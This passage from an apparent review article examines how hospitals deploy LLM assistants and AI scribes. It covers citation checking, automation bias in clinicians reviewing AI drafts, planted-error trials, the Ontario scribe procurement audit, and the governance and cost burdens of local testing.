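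The software in that study found the matching sentence by comparing embeddings, and labeled the match "verified" if the similarity was at least 0.70. But as in retrieval, similar embeddings show only that two sentences are about the same topic, not that one proves the other.

Word-for-word quotations are easier to check than a link to a long document, but *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the quotations LLMs supply often fail to support every detail of the claim. For instance, a quotation might confirm that a patient takes apixaban but not the dose given in the answer.

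Citations may make bad advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with and without an LLM, and its help raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they judged that a cited source supported the LLM's answer, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise, but resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92%. The physicians rated the sources themselves, and those who already believed an answer may have rated its sources generously, so the citations may account for only part of the difference.

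### Highlighting doubt and missing information

A screen could also mark the statements most likely to be wrong, but there is little evidence that this helps. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found only two studies that showed clinicians how certain an AI system was. In one, diagnoses improved overall, but clinicians did worse when the system's displayed certainty was high. The review suggests automation bias as a possible reason.

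*SpanUQ* (2026) describes a method for marking uncertain phrases and warns that readers may assume somebody has checked the unmarked text. The method is weakest when an LLM repeats the same false statement every time. The paper advises designers to make clear that low uncertainty doesn't guarantee a correct answer, but it doesn't report testing this advice with clinicians.

Highlights can mark supporting facts instead of doubtful ones. In *HoT* (2025), such highlights helped people check LLM answers to arithmetic and reading problems faster. It also cites earlier research in which poor highlights made people less accurate. Neither result comes from a hospital.

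The screen has to highlight omissions in the original record, because the missing facts aren't in the summary. *CARE* (2026) tested this with three clinicians, who each reviewed 25 documents. The software flagged source sentences that the summary might have wrongly left out. Clinicians highlighted about half of the flagged sentences themselves. Their own detection of omissions rose by 9.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The study's broader measure counted an omission as found if the software had flagged it, even if the clinician didn't act on the flag. Because flags only help patients when clinicians act on them, a hospital should ask for the clinicians' own detection figure.

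LLMs can also change how certain a diagnosis sounds. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) found that this happened even when the text was fluent and plausible. If "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia" in a summary, the next physician may stop looking for another cause. Instructions to preserve the original certainty reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

### Length and format

Clinicians often complain that assistants write too much. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, wordy and repetitive summaries limited the tool's usefulness. Yet 45% of the summaries weren't thorough enough, and 40% needed corrections. The clinicians also preferred different formats, and adapting the output to each clinician added to the work. The study didn't clearly show that the tool reduced their mental effort.

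*Editing with AI* (2025) describes how doctors edited LLM-drafted answers to patients' questions. The doctors cut the average draft from 356 characters to 264, but they often left advice alone if it was "not completely wrong", even when it differed from their own practice. Shortening a draft evidently doesn't guarantee that the doctor has checked what remains.

It is unclear what answer length best helps clinicians find errors. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) tested different lengths, but with critical-thinking questions rather than clinical ones. Longer answers also took longer to read, so the results don't separate the effect of length from that of time and effort. A sensible default is a short answer that opens with the finding and its date and lets the reader expand the details, but this too is only a recommendation.

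### Reporting a bad answer

Saint-Luc's assistant lets clinicians rate each answer, choose a reason and add a comment. During the pilot, they rated 47 of 815 answers (5.8%). Omission was the most common reason for a negative rating. One physician noticed that the assistant could access imaging reports but not pathology, and an omitted pathology result turned out to be missing from the data connection's index.

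After the hospital-wide launch, clinicians rated fewer than 1% of answers, giving 190 ratings in five months. Yuksel and colleagues think the pilot's volunteers were unusually engaged and knew that researchers were watching them. Rating an answer also takes several clicks. They recommend simpler rating buttons and regular checks on a sample of conversations. Such checks could also find errors that nobody reported.

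### Moving the answer into the record

Clinicians asked for a note or other clinical document for the record in 14.5% of Scout's tasks. If a physician copies a cited answer into a note, the links may not come with it. A colleague could then see "ejection fraction 35%", a measure of how well the heart pumps, without knowing that the figure comes from a four-year-old scan. Including the source's date and type in the sentence itself would preserve the most useful information from the link.

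A tool built into the record system can remove the need to copy and paste. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes such a design at three hospitals in Taiwan. Nurses select a patient in their usual nursing system, which fetches the data and uses an LLM to draft each section of the handover. They then revise and finalise the text in the same system. This removes the risk of pasting into the wrong chart, but nurses still have to read every section.

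### Drafts that do not fit a profession

A good interface can't make up for a draft that a clinician would never have written. Kupferschmidt, O'Doherty and Skorburg (2025), in *Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice*, interviewed 20 clinicians at KidsAbility, a children's rehabilitation centre in Ontario. Ten of them had tried two tools, for three weeks each, that turned a therapist's rough notes into a SOAP note. One was Microsoft's Copilot, and the other was a small LLM trained on the centre's past notes.

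The tools made some ordinary mistakes, such as dropping recommendations or presenting a family's account as something the therapist had observed. Other problems arose because the drafts didn't follow the profession's habits. If a therapist wrote that a child was anxious, the draft might say that the child "has anxiety". One therapist said she couldn't write that, probably because it sounds like a diagnosis, though many readers would accept it as a paraphrase. Therapists also record a lot of news from families in the subjective section, but one found that the tool had left that section empty and moved the news to the plan.

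Therapists also use their notes to remember the people they treat. One who saw about 60 families relied on her notes to recall what she had done with each. Another said that a note "has your sound to it" and found it strange to read one that didn't. A generic draft can satisfy a reviewer but be less useful to the person who later works from it.

The tools also relied on notes that therapists did not always have. Therapists in schools often moved between classrooms and wrote almost nothing until the afternoon. Some therapists wrote fuller notes just for the LLM, and one said that if she was typing anyway, she might as well type the final note. Another skipped the tool 50 to 75% of the time. Several said that writing was not the main burden. A single visit could require a pre-assessment form, a SOAP note and a consent form, and the tools addressed only one of these documents.

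This was a small study at one centre, and both tools are now old. Newer LLMs would probably put text under the right headings more often. But they would still need instructions on which phrases each profession avoids, so members of each profession should try the drafts before a hospital buys the product. Kupferschmidt and colleagues recommend flexible tools that clinicians can choose not to use.

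### Nurses and shared computers

Most of this evidence comes from physicians. Duke's launch in July 2026 did not include registered nurses, but 148 had gained access earlier. Those nurses averaged 36.1 tasks each, compared with 28.3 for attending physicians. In 43.4% of their tasks, they asked Scout to evaluate or work something out, such as a score or whether a patient met certain criteria, while physicians more often asked for summaries. These nurses may have been unusually keen, but the difference in requests suggests that a screen designed around physicians' summaries could suit nurses poorly.

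*Natural Language Processing in Nursing Practice for Clinical Reasoning and Workflow* (Iwase, Teshima and colleagues, 2026) screened 2,889 papers and found only six that evaluated language software in actual nursing practice. The review excluded LLMs, so it provides little evidence about current assistants. One older study it included is still instructive, because clinicians considered 90% of automatic handover summaries in a newborn intensive care unit easy to understand but only 59% helpful.

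Nurses spend much of their time away from a desk. *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation* cites a hospital study in which a mobile bedside application reduced nurses' documentation time. It also notes that many studies of speech assistants for nurses found no significant effect, partly because the tools fitted poorly with existing systems.

No published study seems to have examined LLM assistants on the shared computers that many wards use. An assistant that identifies its user and patient from the open session is convenient there, but it may identify the wrong ones. If a nurse walks away without signing out, the assistant could answer the next person's question using her permissions and her patient's chart, and the question would be logged under her name. Hospitals already face this problem with patient records, but an assistant could make it harder to notice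 because a short answer shows much less of the chart than the pages a nurse would otherwise have opened.

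## How well clinicians catch the assistant's errors

Hospitals rely on clinicians to read and correct the output of nearly every assistant before anyone acts on it. *For the record* cites research in which review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians may catch fewer of an LLM's mistakes, because these usually fit the sentence, whereas a speech recogniser's mistakes often look odd.

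### Counting the errors that get through

A simple formula shows how much depends on the reader:

Errors passed on = outputs × error rate × (1 − share caught)

Take 100 notes, and assume that no note contains more than one error. The rates in this table are illustrations, not measurements:

| Errors passed on per 100 notes | Clinicians catch 50% | Clinicians catch 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of drafts contain an error | 15 | 3 |
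| 10% of drafts contain an error | 5 | 1 |

The worse scribe with careful readers passes on three errors, while the better scribe with careless readers passes on five. Clinicians may also check less carefully when the scribe makes fewer errors. If a hospital switches from the worse scribe to the better one and its clinicians go from catching 90% of errors to catching less than 70%, more errors will reach the record than before. Wu and colleagues warn of this effect in their NOHARM paper.

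To estimate harm, a hospital also has to multiply by the chance that a missed error changes care. If that chance is one in 20, the four results become 0.75, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.05 per 100 notes. A hospital that signs 1,000 notes a day would then see between one changed decision every two days and seven or eight a day.

Some missed errors are more likely to cause harm than others. If clinicians read the medication list closely and skim the rest, most of the errors they miss will be trivial. If they mostly miss omissions, such as a follow-up scan that nobody ordered, the missed errors may be more harmful than average. A hospital can measure the error rate by auditing drafts, but it can measure the share of errors that clinicians catch only if it keeps the drafts and compares them with the signed notes.

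### Why careful readers miss errors

Automation bias predates LLMs. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which covered aviation, medicine and the military and attributed over-reliance on machines to limited attention. People with several things to do pay less attention to the task that a machine usually gets right. This is often sensible in a clinic, because the patient in the room needs attention more than the previous patient's note does.

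Checking also takes time. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. At that pace, a physician with 20 visits a day would spend an hour and a half editing. A hospital that bought the scribe to save time is unlikely to set aside that much.

There is limited evidence that time pressure makes people accept more bad advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image, saw an AI system's estimate and could then revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), they first judged correctly whether the figure was above 25%, then switched to the wrong side of that threshold after seeing the AI's estimate. In another 29, the AI's estimate led them to correct a mistake. The rate of switching from right to wrong was about the same with and without time pressure, but the experts'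 estimates were less accurate under pressure. The numbers are too small for firm conclusions, and the AI analysed images instead of writing text.

Fluent writing probably makes an assistant's errors harder to catch. Readers often take clumsy wording as a sign that the writer was careless or confused, and LLMs rarely write clumsily. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls this concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

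Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one hears. If the assistant's draft opens with "acid reflux", the physician may read the rest of the history with reflux in mind and give too little weight to the pain that came on when the patient walked uphill. A colleague's opinion can have the same effect. An assistant whose answer appears before the clinician has thought about the case produces both anchoring and overreliance, because the answer comes first and the machine is usually right.

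Omissions are even harder to catch, because the physician needs her own idea of what the plan should contain to notice a missing referral. If she signs her notes in the evening, she also has to remember what each patient said that morning.

### Deliberately wrong advice

Researchers can measure automation bias most directly by inserting errors into an assistant's recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, ordinary resources or both. Half of them received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and the other half received error-free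 ones.

Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in scored the participants' diagnostic reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% in the group given error-free advice and 73.3% in the group given flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. If the errors didn't affect the flawed-advice group's scores on the three cases without errors, the loss on the cases with errors must have been about twice the average, or 28 percentage points.

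Participants could have ignored the advice, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of them consulted ChatGPT. The trial doesn't show what share of the errors physicians caught. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. GPT-4o is now an old model, but that matters little because the researchers wrote the errors.

An older experiment with mammograms found a much larger effect. As *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

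| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The review cautions against applying the figures to clinical practice. Radiologists would probably stop trusting a real product that was wrong in 30% of cases, and would then catch more of its errors.

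*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* comes closer to measuring how often physicians catch an LLM's errors. In the study, 46 physicians answered 736 dermatology questions, saw the LLM's answer with its sources, and could then change their own answer. In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the LLM's was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of them (65%).

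That figure leaves out the questions on which both were wrong. The paper's counts imply that there were 44 of these, and that the physician didn't reach the right answer on any of them. In total, the LLM was wrong on 92 questions, and the physician ended up right on 31 of them (34%). Physicians had been right on 52% of the same 92 questions before they saw the LLM's answer. Few physicians will catch an error on a question they couldn't have answered themselves, yet an assistant would be most useful on those questions.

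*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a contrasting result: pathologists lost accuracy by adopting a wrong AI output in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. The rate is this low mainly because the AI was wrong only 120 times. When it was wrong, pathologists lost accuracy this way about one time in ten. With a weaker model, the 0.2% would rise even if the pathologists were just as careful. They still resisted bad advice much better than the radiologists did, perhaps because they had the tissue image in front of them and their AI was wrong less often.

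### Editing hospital summaries at NYU Langone

Reviewing a draft is a different task from answering a question. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) studied the "hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that tells what happened during the stay. They took 100 general medicine admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York from December 2023, each four to eight days long. For each admission, they had one hospital course written by the patient's own clinicians and another drafted by an Epic tool using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

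Ten resident physicians edited the drafts without knowing who or what had written them. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to improve each draft. Eight senior hospital physicians, also unaware of the source, then compared the edited versions in pairs.

Residents changed 31.5% of the text in the AI drafts and 44.8% in the clinicians' drafts, measured as character changes divided by the length of the longer version. This difference is partly due to the AI drafts being longer. In raw counts, residents changed 617 characters in the AI drafts and 782 in the clinicians', a difference that was not statistically significant.

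The senior physicians rated the edited AI versions as more complete and found no difference in overall quality, but the edited AI versions contained more unsupported claims. When reviewers compared 200 pairs for unsupported claims, they saw no difference in 129, preferred the clinician-drafted version in 52 and preferred the AI version in 19. In 43 of the 52, the clinician-drafted version was only slightly better. The reviewers blamed many of the errors on awkward wording and events in the wrong order.

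A hospital that judged quality by the amount of editing would have concluded that the AI drafts were better in every way. Light editing can mean that a draft is good or that the editor missed its faults, and at NYU Langone both were probably true. Small and colleagues didn't count the unsupported claims before editing, so the share that editors caught is unknown. They also didn't assess whether the remaining errors could have harmed a patient.

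Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, point out that the residents had ten minutes to review patients they had never met, which may have made subtle mistakes harder to spot. A physician who had treated the patient all week would have known that the fever came before the operation, but she might have had less than three minutes to edit the summary.

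In 2023, models could read so little text that the tool had to summarise summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. Newer models don't need this, and NYU Langone has since added links from each fact to the original note. In Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, Small says busy people are especially prone to automation bias because "it is easy to just copy and paste". The health system plans a randomised trial in which only some clinicians have the tool.

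### Drafts of messages to patients

When an assistant drafts replies to patients' messages, clinicians can discard the drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to look for errors in 1,570 drafts from actual care, of which clinicians had used 132. The checker found 0.27 errors per draft in those they used and 0.69 in those they discarded, so clinicians were evidently choosing the better ones.

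Clinicians seem to have been best at rejecting obvious failures. Drafts that didn't fully answer the patient's question, contained another patient's data or greeted the patient by the wrong name were less common among those clinicians used. Some less obvious errors were slightly more common in the drafts they used, including failing to tell a patient to seek more urgent care (by 1.1 percentage points) and leaving out advice on which symptoms should prompt a call (by 0.4 points).

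A difference of 1.1 points among only 132 used drafts is one or two messages and could easily be chance. Clinicians may also have fixed some of these drafts before sending them. The pattern fits the idea that a reader notices a wrong name more easily than a missing warning, but experiments with planted omissions would test that idea much better.

### Good advice that physicians leave out

The formula for missed errors does not count cases in which a clinician rejects advice that would have helped the patient. If the assistant suggests a needed test and the clinician decides against it, the patient is no better off than if the assistant had not suggested it.

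Wu and colleagues studied this with 101 board-certified US physicians in general fields such as internal, family and emergency medicine. Each physician wrote management plans for six of the NOHARM cases, two in each of three conditions. In the first, they could use internet searches and reference works but no AI. In the second, they also had a chat window with GPT-5.4, one of the strongest models at the time of the study in April 2026. In the third, they could use anything, including commercial clinical AI tools. The researchers varied the order of the conditions and scored all 606 plans with the same method they used for LLMs.

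Plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. The gap was wider between physicians who used AI and those who didn't, although physicians who choose to use AI may differ in other ways. Seventy-two of the 101 physicians sent the GPT-5.4 assistant at least one message. They averaged 1.8 messages in the cases where they messaged it, and those who sent more didn't write better plans.

Physicians with AI still scored below many AI systems working alone. One reason, based on the chat transcripts, is that physicians often left out actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested and the experts considered appropriate. Physicians also thought of good actions that GPT-5.4 had not suggested. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, including the bad ones, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' actual plans and GPT-5.4's recommendations in those chats.

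Some of this gap may come from the scoring, which rewards completeness. A physician may leave out a routine follow-up visit because she takes it for granted. She may also write less because typing a long plan for an imaginary patient is tedious. But physicians and LLMs were asked for nearly the same thing, and a colleague carrying out a physician's plan wouldn't know what she had taken for granted. The study doesn't show how many omissions were deliberate.

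*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two earlier trials of GPT-4 by Goh and colleagues that found a similar gap. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the second, physicians with access to GPT-4 made better management decisions but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

In the dermatology study, physicians who were wrong adopted the LLM's correct answer in 110 of 171 decisions (64%), so they passed up good advice at about the same rate as they gave in to bad advice. Telling them to be more sceptical might therefore have protected some right answers but left more wrong ones uncorrected. On balance the LLM helped, as physicians changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Hospitals need clinicians who can tell good advice from bad, a skill they won't learn from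 a general warning that AI makes mistakes.

### Loss of skill

Clinicians can catch errors only if they know enough to recognise them. If an assistant does the work for years, clinicians may lose some of that knowledge, and trainees may never acquire it. For example, an intern who edits the assistant's summary of a patient's hospital stay can sign it without working out why the team changed the antibiotic on day three, which they would have to do if they wrote the summary themselves.

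Concern that assistants will erode clinicians' skills and judgement is common. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) describes hospitals adopting safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. Subramanian and Rosner want hospitals to monitor for deskilling, and ask whether clinicians will start to copy an assistant's habits, including its errors and biases. These are reasonable predictions rather than measured effects.

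Experiments that give clinicians wrong advice don't measure loss of skill. A radiologist who accepts a false suggestion may rate the same mammogram correctly the next day without one. To measure a decline, researchers would have to test clinicians without the assistant before and after months of use, and compare them with colleagues who had not used it.

### Forming a view first

One remedy is to have clinicians commit to an answer before the assistant shows its own. This should reduce anchoring, and it leaves a record of how often clinicians change their minds. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians try different ways of working with AI on diagnoses. According to *AI Consilium*, clinicians did better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first or second opinion, but working together was not clearly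 better than the AI alone.

Recording an answer before seeing the LLM's doesn't fully protect clinicians from its errors either. The physicians in the dermatology study all did this, and they still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the LLM was wrong. Because they all answered first, the study can't show whether they would have done worse if they had seen the LLM's answer first.

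Physicians can write down their own diagnosis before asking for advice on a difficult case, which takes little time. This makes less sense with an ambient scribe, because a physician who has to write the note first doesn't need the draft. She could instead jot down the diagnosis, any change of medication and the follow-up as the patient leaves, then check the draft against that list, which would also help her notice omissions.

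### Directed checks of high-risk fields

Another approach is to tell clinicians where to look. In Fox and colleagues' audit of three scribes, errors were concentrated in allergies and medication, invented patient details, and physical examinations recorded for telephone calls. The software could prompt the physician to confirm each new allergy and changed dose separately before she signs, and could leave the examination section out of telephone notes.

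No published trial seems to have tested requiring clinicians to confirm the allergies and medication in scribe notes. These fields made up only 18% of the audit's findings, so even a perfect check of them would leave most errors in place. It could still prevent a larger share of the harm, because a wrong dose is more dangerous than most errors. The main risk is that clinicians will click "confirm" out of habit after a few weeks. Small and colleagues say researchers still have to establish whether asking clinicians to attest that they have checked the notes, or warning them about hallucinations, improves the notes.

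Training and explanations have a poor record on their own. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, however, so it can't show whether the training helped. *AI Consilium* also describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

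### Automated checking

Software doesn't get tired, so a second program could check every draft before the clinician sees it. In the illustration with 30 errors per 100 notes, clinicians who catch half the errors miss 15. If a checker first removes 60% of the errors, 12 remain, and clinicians who still catch half miss 6.

This calculation assumes that the errors the checker misses are no harder for clinicians to spot than the ones it catches. They may be harder, since a plausible false statement can get past both. Clinicians may also read a note less carefully if they know that software has already checked it. But even if they caught none of the remaining 12 errors, fewer would reach the record than the 15 that got through without the checker.

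Most checkers flag possible errors and leave the decision to the clinician, so they still depend on the clinician's attention. The checker in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails* found 1,025 errors in 1,570 drafts, about two for every three messages. A clinician who saw that many flags, some of them false or trivial, might soon dismiss them all. The number of flags also depends heavily on the checker's instructions, as it did in Fox and colleagues' audit, so a hospital has to choose how strict the checker should be. A setting that suits an audit may produce too many flags for a busy clinic.

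Hospitals can test any of these remedies by planting errors, including omissions, in practice drafts that never enter a patient's record. Clinicians would edit the drafts at their normal speed, with and without the remedy, and the hospital would count the errors they caught. It should also include correct drafts and count how often clinicians removed something that was right.

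## Governance, monitoring, law and cost

A physician can correct a scribe's draft, but she usually can't choose the scribe, see how often it fails for her colleagues or stop the vendor from changing it, so the hospital is responsible for these tasks. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of legal and ethical questions, recommends that governance begin before the purchase and continue until the hospital stops using the product, with a named owner for each task. The table shows one reasonable way to divide the work.

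| Decision | Who could own it | What can go wrong if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a use | A committee of clinicians, pharmacists and IT staff | Staff ask a letter-writing tool about drug doses |
| Build or buy | Purchasing and IT leads, with a clinical veto | The hospital buys a scribe that often records the wrong drug |
| Test locally | A clinical lead and a data analyst | The assistant can't read the hospital's scanned letters and misses an allergy |
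| Train staff | Heads of department | A nurse searches two years of notes and believes she has searched them all |
| Launch | The clinical lead, with authority to pause | A fault reaches every ward on the same day |
| Monitor | A patient safety lead | Dose errors become more common and nobody notices |
| Update or withdraw | The committee, after notice from the vendor | The hospital relies on tests of a version it no longer runs |

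### Deciding what to allow

A committee should approve each use of a chatbot rather than the product as a whole, because the same chatbot can draft a letter to an insurer or choose an antibiotic, and the second use is far more dangerous. Muhammad Siddiqui, chief information officer of Reid Health in Indiana, said his organisation learned the hard way that "a promising tool is not a good enough reason to start" (Becker's Hospital Review's *AI regrets?*). It now starts with the problem it wants to solve.

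Hospital staff can use public chatbots even if their hospital has not approved any. ECRI, an independent US patient safety organisation, ranked misuse of AI chatbots first among its health technology hazards for 2026. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* reports that, when asked, one chatbot said staff could place an electrosurgical return electrode, a pad that carries current safely out of the body, over a patient's shoulder blade. Following that advice could burn the patient.

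ECRI chooses its hazards from incident investigations, reporting databases and its own tests, so the ranking reflects expert judgement about priorities rather than a count of injuries. ECRI tested general chatbots and excluded those designed for healthcare, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*. So the ranking is a good reason to give staff an approved alternative to general chatbots, but it is weak evidence about scribes or assistants built into the health record.

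Hospital leaders still refuse some uses. In a November 2025 survey released by the vendor Carta Healthcare, they considered unsupervised AI risky in high-stakes care because of doubts about data accuracy and patient safety (Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI*). Arnett, in the trade magazine *24×7*, interviewed Keith Morse of Stanford Medicine Children's Health, where staff use LLMs largely for administrative tasks. Morse wants staff to gain experience with those tasks before the hospital discusses using LLMs to identify sepsis or guide direct care.

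That reason concerns the staff's readiness more than the LLM's ability, so a better model wouldn't fully address it. But refusing to deploy an LLM can harm patients who would get no timely advice without it, so a committee should compare a proposed use with the care those patients get now.

### Build or buy

Boston Children's Hospital built its own chatbot, InternalGPT, on OpenAI's models and later connected it to the hospital's internal documents. The hospital is now starting to adopt OpenAI for Healthcare, a commercial product, while it evaluates whether to switch. Sarah Lindenauer, who works on the hospital's innovation strategy, told Arnett that a partnership will probably make more sense in the long term, given the resources needed and the pace of change.

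Building an assistant in-house gives a hospital more control over its data and the timing of changes, but the hospital needs engineers to maintain the system. Buying one shifts much of the engineering to the vendor. The hospital still has to check whether the product works for its own patients, and if its purchasing process is weak, it can end up barely checking at all.

### How Ontario chose its scribes

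Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, approved 20 scribe vendors that healthcare providers can buy from. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the agency selected them.

Vendors first declared that they met the basic requirements. Supply Ontario then scored the vendors, partly on two accuracy tests. It sent every vendor the same two simulated recordings of a clinician and a patient. The vendors ran the recordings through their own AI scribes, with no evaluator watching, and returned the notes with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health judged the notes.

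All 20 approved scribes made errors. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests. Some notes included "no masses found", although nobody in the recordings had discussed masses. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

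These figures count vendors, and each vendor produced notes from only two recordings. The 12 scribes that got a drug wrong make up 60% of the products, but this doesn't mean that 60% of their notes would contain such an error. Two recordings are also too few to rank the scribes. They were enough to show that the products needed more testing before approval, and the scoring system made such errors cheap:

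| Criterion | Points available | Average for the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 (30%) | 136 |
| Clinical format, including several speakers | 47 (9%) | 43 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 (4%) | 12 |
| Bias controls | 10 (2%) | 6 |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 (2%) | 3 |
| All criteria, including those not listed here | 530 | 405 |

A vendor needed 371 points in total to pass, and no criterion had its own minimum. A vendor whose scribe earned no points for accuracy could still score up to 510, but one with no points for its presence in Ontario needed full marks on everything else to reach 371.

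Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's view that accuracy, security and bias deserved more weight, arguing that the mandatory first stage and the scored stage together gave them enough. But vendors passed the first stage by declaring that they complied with its requirements. Eleven of the 20 vendors had not submitted an outside security audit or certification, and five had not submitted threat and privacy assessments. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (2026), doctors who use scribes called this reliance on vendors' claims a more significant finding than the hallucinations. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores and require evidence of bias testing in future, and to consider live demonstrations.

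CP24 (2026) reported that Stephen Crawford, the provincial minister responsible for procurement, responded to the audit by stressing that humans are still part of the process. OntarioMD had advised doctors to review their notes, but the approved scribes did not have to make doctors confirm they had done so. Clinicians miss many errors even when they do review notes, so their involvement is a poor reason to give accuracy only 4% of the score.

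### Local testing and the burden on smaller hospitals

A hospital can make a better choice of AI scribe by testing products on recordings from its own clinics and rejecting any that makes too many medication errors, whatever its other scores. It can take some of its other checks from an existing checklist. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes one that a National Health Service (NHS) trust developed from problems it met in its own AI projects, mainly software that detects fractures. The trust has tried the checklist in later projects but has not validated it independently.

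Testing takes more staff time per summary at small hospitals. One person working at the speed of the clinicians in the VeriFact study would need about 120 hours to check 100 summaries of 30 statements each. A hospital that produces 200 summaries a day and repeats the test once a year would spend about six seconds on testing per summary, while one that produces ten a day would spend two minutes. Clinicians in one of the earlier studies saved an average of 18 seconds per visit with automatic summaries, so a small hospital could spend more time testing such a tool than its clinicians save.

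A small hospital also has to pay for a connection to its record system, a security review and staff who can interpret the results. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* advises health systems to check, before they adopt a tool, whether they have the data staff to test it locally and monitor it later. Falling LLM prices reduce the cost of each question but not these fixed costs.

For *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulizio, Dua and colleagues held focus groups with 19 clinicians, developers, administrators and others at the Texas Medical Center in Houston. Participants worried that most testing happens at well-resourced academic centres, whose patients and systems differ from those of rural and poorer hospitals. One developer described a "vicious cycle" in which a hospital buys AI to become more efficient, has to see more patients to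 pay for it, and then has less time to check its output. The study did not measure this effect, and the researchers had recruited people with experience leading AI work, but the prediction is plausible for a hospital with little money to spare.

Small hospitals could share the cost of testing by pooling test recordings and publishing their results. Each hospital would still need a short local test, because shared results can't show whether its microphones work or whether its data connection omits letters from outside the hospital.

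### Training and launch at Boston Children's

Staff who are given an approved chatbot may not use it. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* (Rader, Rai and colleagues, 2026) covers the first 14 months of InternalGPT, from December 2023 to January 2025. HIPAA is the main US health privacy law.

About 15,800 employees could ask for access to the chatbot, and 2,149 (13.6%) did. Of those, 721 never logged in and another 294 logged in but never used it. The remaining 1,134, about 7% of those eligible, used it at least once. Among the 823 users who had had access for at least six months, 44% had used it in only one or two months.

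The researchers asked people who had signed up for the assistant why they had never used it or had soon stopped. Just over half (51.4%) said they had not had time to explore it, 21.8% could not work out how to use it, and only 5.6% wanted better answers. However, just 142 people replied, a response rate of 10.3%, and the survey left out the 86% of employees who never asked for access, so lack of time may not be the main reason across the hospital.

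In the survey, 92 regular users estimated that the chatbot made them 30% more productive on average, but nobody measured their output. From these estimates, Rader and colleagues calculated that the chatbot was worth $6.3 million to $18.9 million a year. The lower figure assumes that regular users who didn't reply gained 5%, and the higher figure assumes that they gained 30%. The chatbot ran on models that are now old, such as GPT-4, and was separate from the patient record, so a current assistant inside the record might be used more.

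An optional evening course won't help much if staff lack time to learn a tool. Arnett reports that Boston Children's has written roughly 450 prompts for staff to copy, and that Stanford Medicine Children's Health runs practice sessions. Neither example shows that training improves patient care. For clinical uses, staff need paid time to practise on realistic cases and to learn what information the assistant can't access.

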